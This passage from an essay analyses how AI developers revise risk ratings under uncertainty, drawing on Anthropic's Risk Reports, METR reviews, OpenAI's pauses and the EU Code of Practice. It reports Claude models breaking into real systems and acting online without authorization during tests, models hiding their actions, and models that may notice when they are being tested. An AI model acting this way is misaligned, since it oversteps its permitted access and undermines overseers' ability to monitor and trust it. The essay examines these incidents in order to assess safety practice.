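|---|---|
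| October 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | low |

In the last two rows, changes in the label don't match changes in Anthropic's view of the risk. In April, Anthropic said the risk had gone up but kept the label. It had seen a new model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of that model had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. In August it raised the label, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the old one. Someone who followed only the labels would have missed the April increase in risk and might have overestimated the change in August.

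Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August builds its argument from eight claims. In outline:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to plan at length without leaving signs of it in their written reasoning.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do catastrophic harm.
- Severe misalignment that shows up across most situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Misalignment that appears only in rare situations is harder to exclude, but the expected harm from it is low.
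- If something did go wrong, the company would probably stop it before it became a catastrophe.
- The list of ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe is good enough, and the risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Mowshowitz accepted most of these conclusions but was less confident in the reasons for them. He thought the company's uncertainty was enough by itself to justify "low". He also noticed that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberate misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. If the words mean the same thing throughout, the overall risk was never "very low", and the company didn't need extra caution to reach "low". More likely the words don't have fixed meanings, in which case a change from one to the other means less than it seems to.

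Many of the other claims depend on the first, so doubt about it affects most of the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that tests for misalignment and the safeguards would both lose much of their value if models did have strong covert capabilities. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the first claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. A company that is 99 percent sure of the claim should put the overall chance at about 2 in 10,000. If its confidence drops to 95 percent, its estimate should rise to about 6 in 10,000.

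This makes the phrase "likely still support" hard to interpret, since Anthropic's wording fits two readings. "Very low" may have been the risk if the arguments hold. In that case, the estimate should already have included the chance that they don't, and growing doubt about them was a reason to raise it, as in the argument for a floor under very small estimates. Or "very low" may already have included that chance, in which case calling the risk "low" was purely a precaution.

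### Uncertainty or bad news?

The doubt that changed the rating was mostly about behavior. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in the test environment had connected them to the internet. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access.

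It was surprising that the Claude models went ahead against real targets, but not that they could break into a computer, since the tests existed to measure that ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The best-known case in which a company raised a risk rating because of uncertainty is therefore only partly about uncertain capability, which enters through the claim about covert abilities.

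"Increased uncertainty" is also a debatable name for what happened. Before the incidents, a reasonable person might have thought that Claude would rarely attack a real system and that the company would soon notice if it did. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. The incidents and the delay in finding them are both evidence that the risk is higher than it looked. Because they raise the best guess as well as widening the range around it, a developer should raise its estimate even if it thinks uncertainty doesn't always push estimates in the same direction.

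The August report changed another rating with much less ambiguity. The Next Web reported that Anthropic revised its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons after discovering that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as a quiet downgrade after the fact. The rating changed because the February assessment had assumed safeguards that were partly missing, not because anyone had learned something new about what the models could do.

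Ord and colleagues had no figures on how often risk assessments contain serious flaws, but the February report provides a little direct evidence. One of its four ratings rested on a factual mistake about the safeguards, and another on evidence that an outside reviewer found inadequate. Four ratings from one company are a tiny sample, and neither problem showed that a catastrophe had been likely. Still, the two problems suggest that the chance of a flaw in such an assessment is well above 1 in 1,000.

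### Less confidence about automated research

The section on automated research is the part of the August report most clearly about capability. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and "low" in August. It had also changed the threshold to "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company judged that such a doubling had not happened but was less sure than before, because its most concrete tests had saturated.

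The available measures differ on how far Anthropic's strongest internal model, Model 2, is ahead of Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. On a composite capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the capability of a model that Anthropic built for internal work.

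Even good scores would leave the threshold hard to judge, because the pace of research depends on more than the model. In the February survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled productivity. Suppose that applies to half of the work on better models, and that the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, goes no faster. The work then takes 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 of the time, so progress is 1.33 times as fast. If AI did its half instantly, the pace would exactly double. A company that doesn't know whether AI speeds up 40 or 60 percent of the work can't tell from the model's skill alone whether progress could reach the threshold.

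METR examined this judgment with far more access than it had in February, including a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

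Those two findings are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low. The change of policy matters here because, under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was below the threshold and would have had to treat it as over if it had plausibly crossed. Under version 3, the company can disagree with its reviewer, publish its reasons and carry on.

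METR's other review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz, the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. METR and Anthropic had a similar disagreement in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's main concern then was that models may notice when someone is testing them, which would weaken the tests for misalignment. The August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

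Outside reviewers have thus agreed with Anthropic's labels more readily than with its arguments. Their agreement is some reassurance about the labels, but it isn't fully independent. METR and Anthropic both rely on the absence of a catastrophe so far, which is weak evidence about models that are only a few months old.

Mowshowitz had a different worry about the rewritten thresholds. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it is technically under the threshold. He thinks recent release decisions have mostly been good. But a threshold that moves when a model approaches it can no longer serve as a promise, and he would like companies to honor thresholds even when they think the crossing shouldn't count.

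### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI responded to uncertainty in 2026 mainly by slowing down. It delayed Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. On August 18, it also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported that month. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

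Conditions favored waiting more here than in many of the earlier examples of delay. The pause was short, and OpenAI could end it at any time and had a specific problem to fix. Holding up training is expensive for OpenAI, but customers lost no existing product. The September pause was about whether OpenAI could contain a model whose behavior it did not fully control, so the Astra delay is the clearer case of uncertainty about capability.

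In the same November document, OpenAI introduced safety cases and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release. Because a safety case can rest on safeguards, a company can still make one when its models are too capable for it to rule out dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had made a similar change in September 2025, when its framework called for safety-case reviews before the public release of any model that had reached a critical capability level, and extended these reviews to some large internal uses.

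Anthropic's Risk Reports are similar to these. All three companies now have to argue about the model and its safeguards together, which is closer to what people care about than a test score. But this adds uncertainty, because readers of a safety case must also judge how well the filters work and whether anyone has left them switched off.

### The EU's safety margin

European regulators have dealt with the question directly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, and to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. When they compare the estimated risk with that level, they have to include a safety margin.

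Under the code, the margin should allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk, for example because a model may become more capable after the assessment. It should also allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Finally, it should allow for the chance that safeguards fail or that someone gets around them.

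A company that follows this procedure adds its caution when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It doesn't have to inflate the estimate first, the mistake Nichols and Zeckhauser thought cancer regulators made. Suppose a company will accept a 1 percent chance of some harm and applies a fourfold safety margin. The highest estimate it can accept is 0.25 percent, so it can go ahead with a model whose estimated risk is 0.2 percent but not with one at 0.4 percent. If its tests become less reliable, but not clearly more likely to overstate or understate the risk, it can leave both estimates alone and widen the margin to sixfold. That lowers the highest acceptable estimate to about 0.17 percent, which rules out the first model too.

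The code lets the company choose the size of the margin, so long as it is appropriate to the risk. This is a large gap, because a company could satisfy the wording with a factor of 1.1. The reference to past accuracy is the most promising part, because it gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic's mistaken February rating for biology and METR's finding on automated research would both count as evidence of past accuracy. Few other companies have published enough ratings for anyone to work out how accurate those ratings have been.

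The code also calls for a company to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model, when a risk is not acceptable. This is closer to Anthropic's old policy than to its new one, though the code applies the test to the risk that remains after safeguards rather than to capability.

### Estimate, rating or safeguard

When a company's main problem was not knowing what a model could do, it usually changed the safeguards. Most clear changes in risk estimates followed new facts about how models behaved or which safeguards were running.

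| Decision | What was unclear or new | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Whether it could help novices make weapons | Safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Whether a later version would reach the critical level for cyberattacks | Preparations for safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Whether it could help novices cause biological harm | Safeguards, and the capability label that triggers them |
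| Anthropic on novel weapons, February 2026 | How the threat would work at all | Rating |
| Anthropic on automated research, February 2026 | Whether a score above the rule-out line meant anything | Nothing |
| Anthropic on misalignment, April 2026 | New evidence of misaligned actions | Estimate |
| Anthropic on misalignment, August 2026 | Break-ins during tests, and doubt about the arguments | Rating, and perhaps the estimate |
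| Anthropic on known weapons, August 2026 | Filters found to be off | Estimate and rating |
| Anthropic on automated research, August 2026 | Saturated tests | Rating and stated confidence |
| OpenAI's delay of Astra, August 2026 | Whether it had critical cyber capabilities | Pace of release |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | Whether the company could contain its models | Pace of development |
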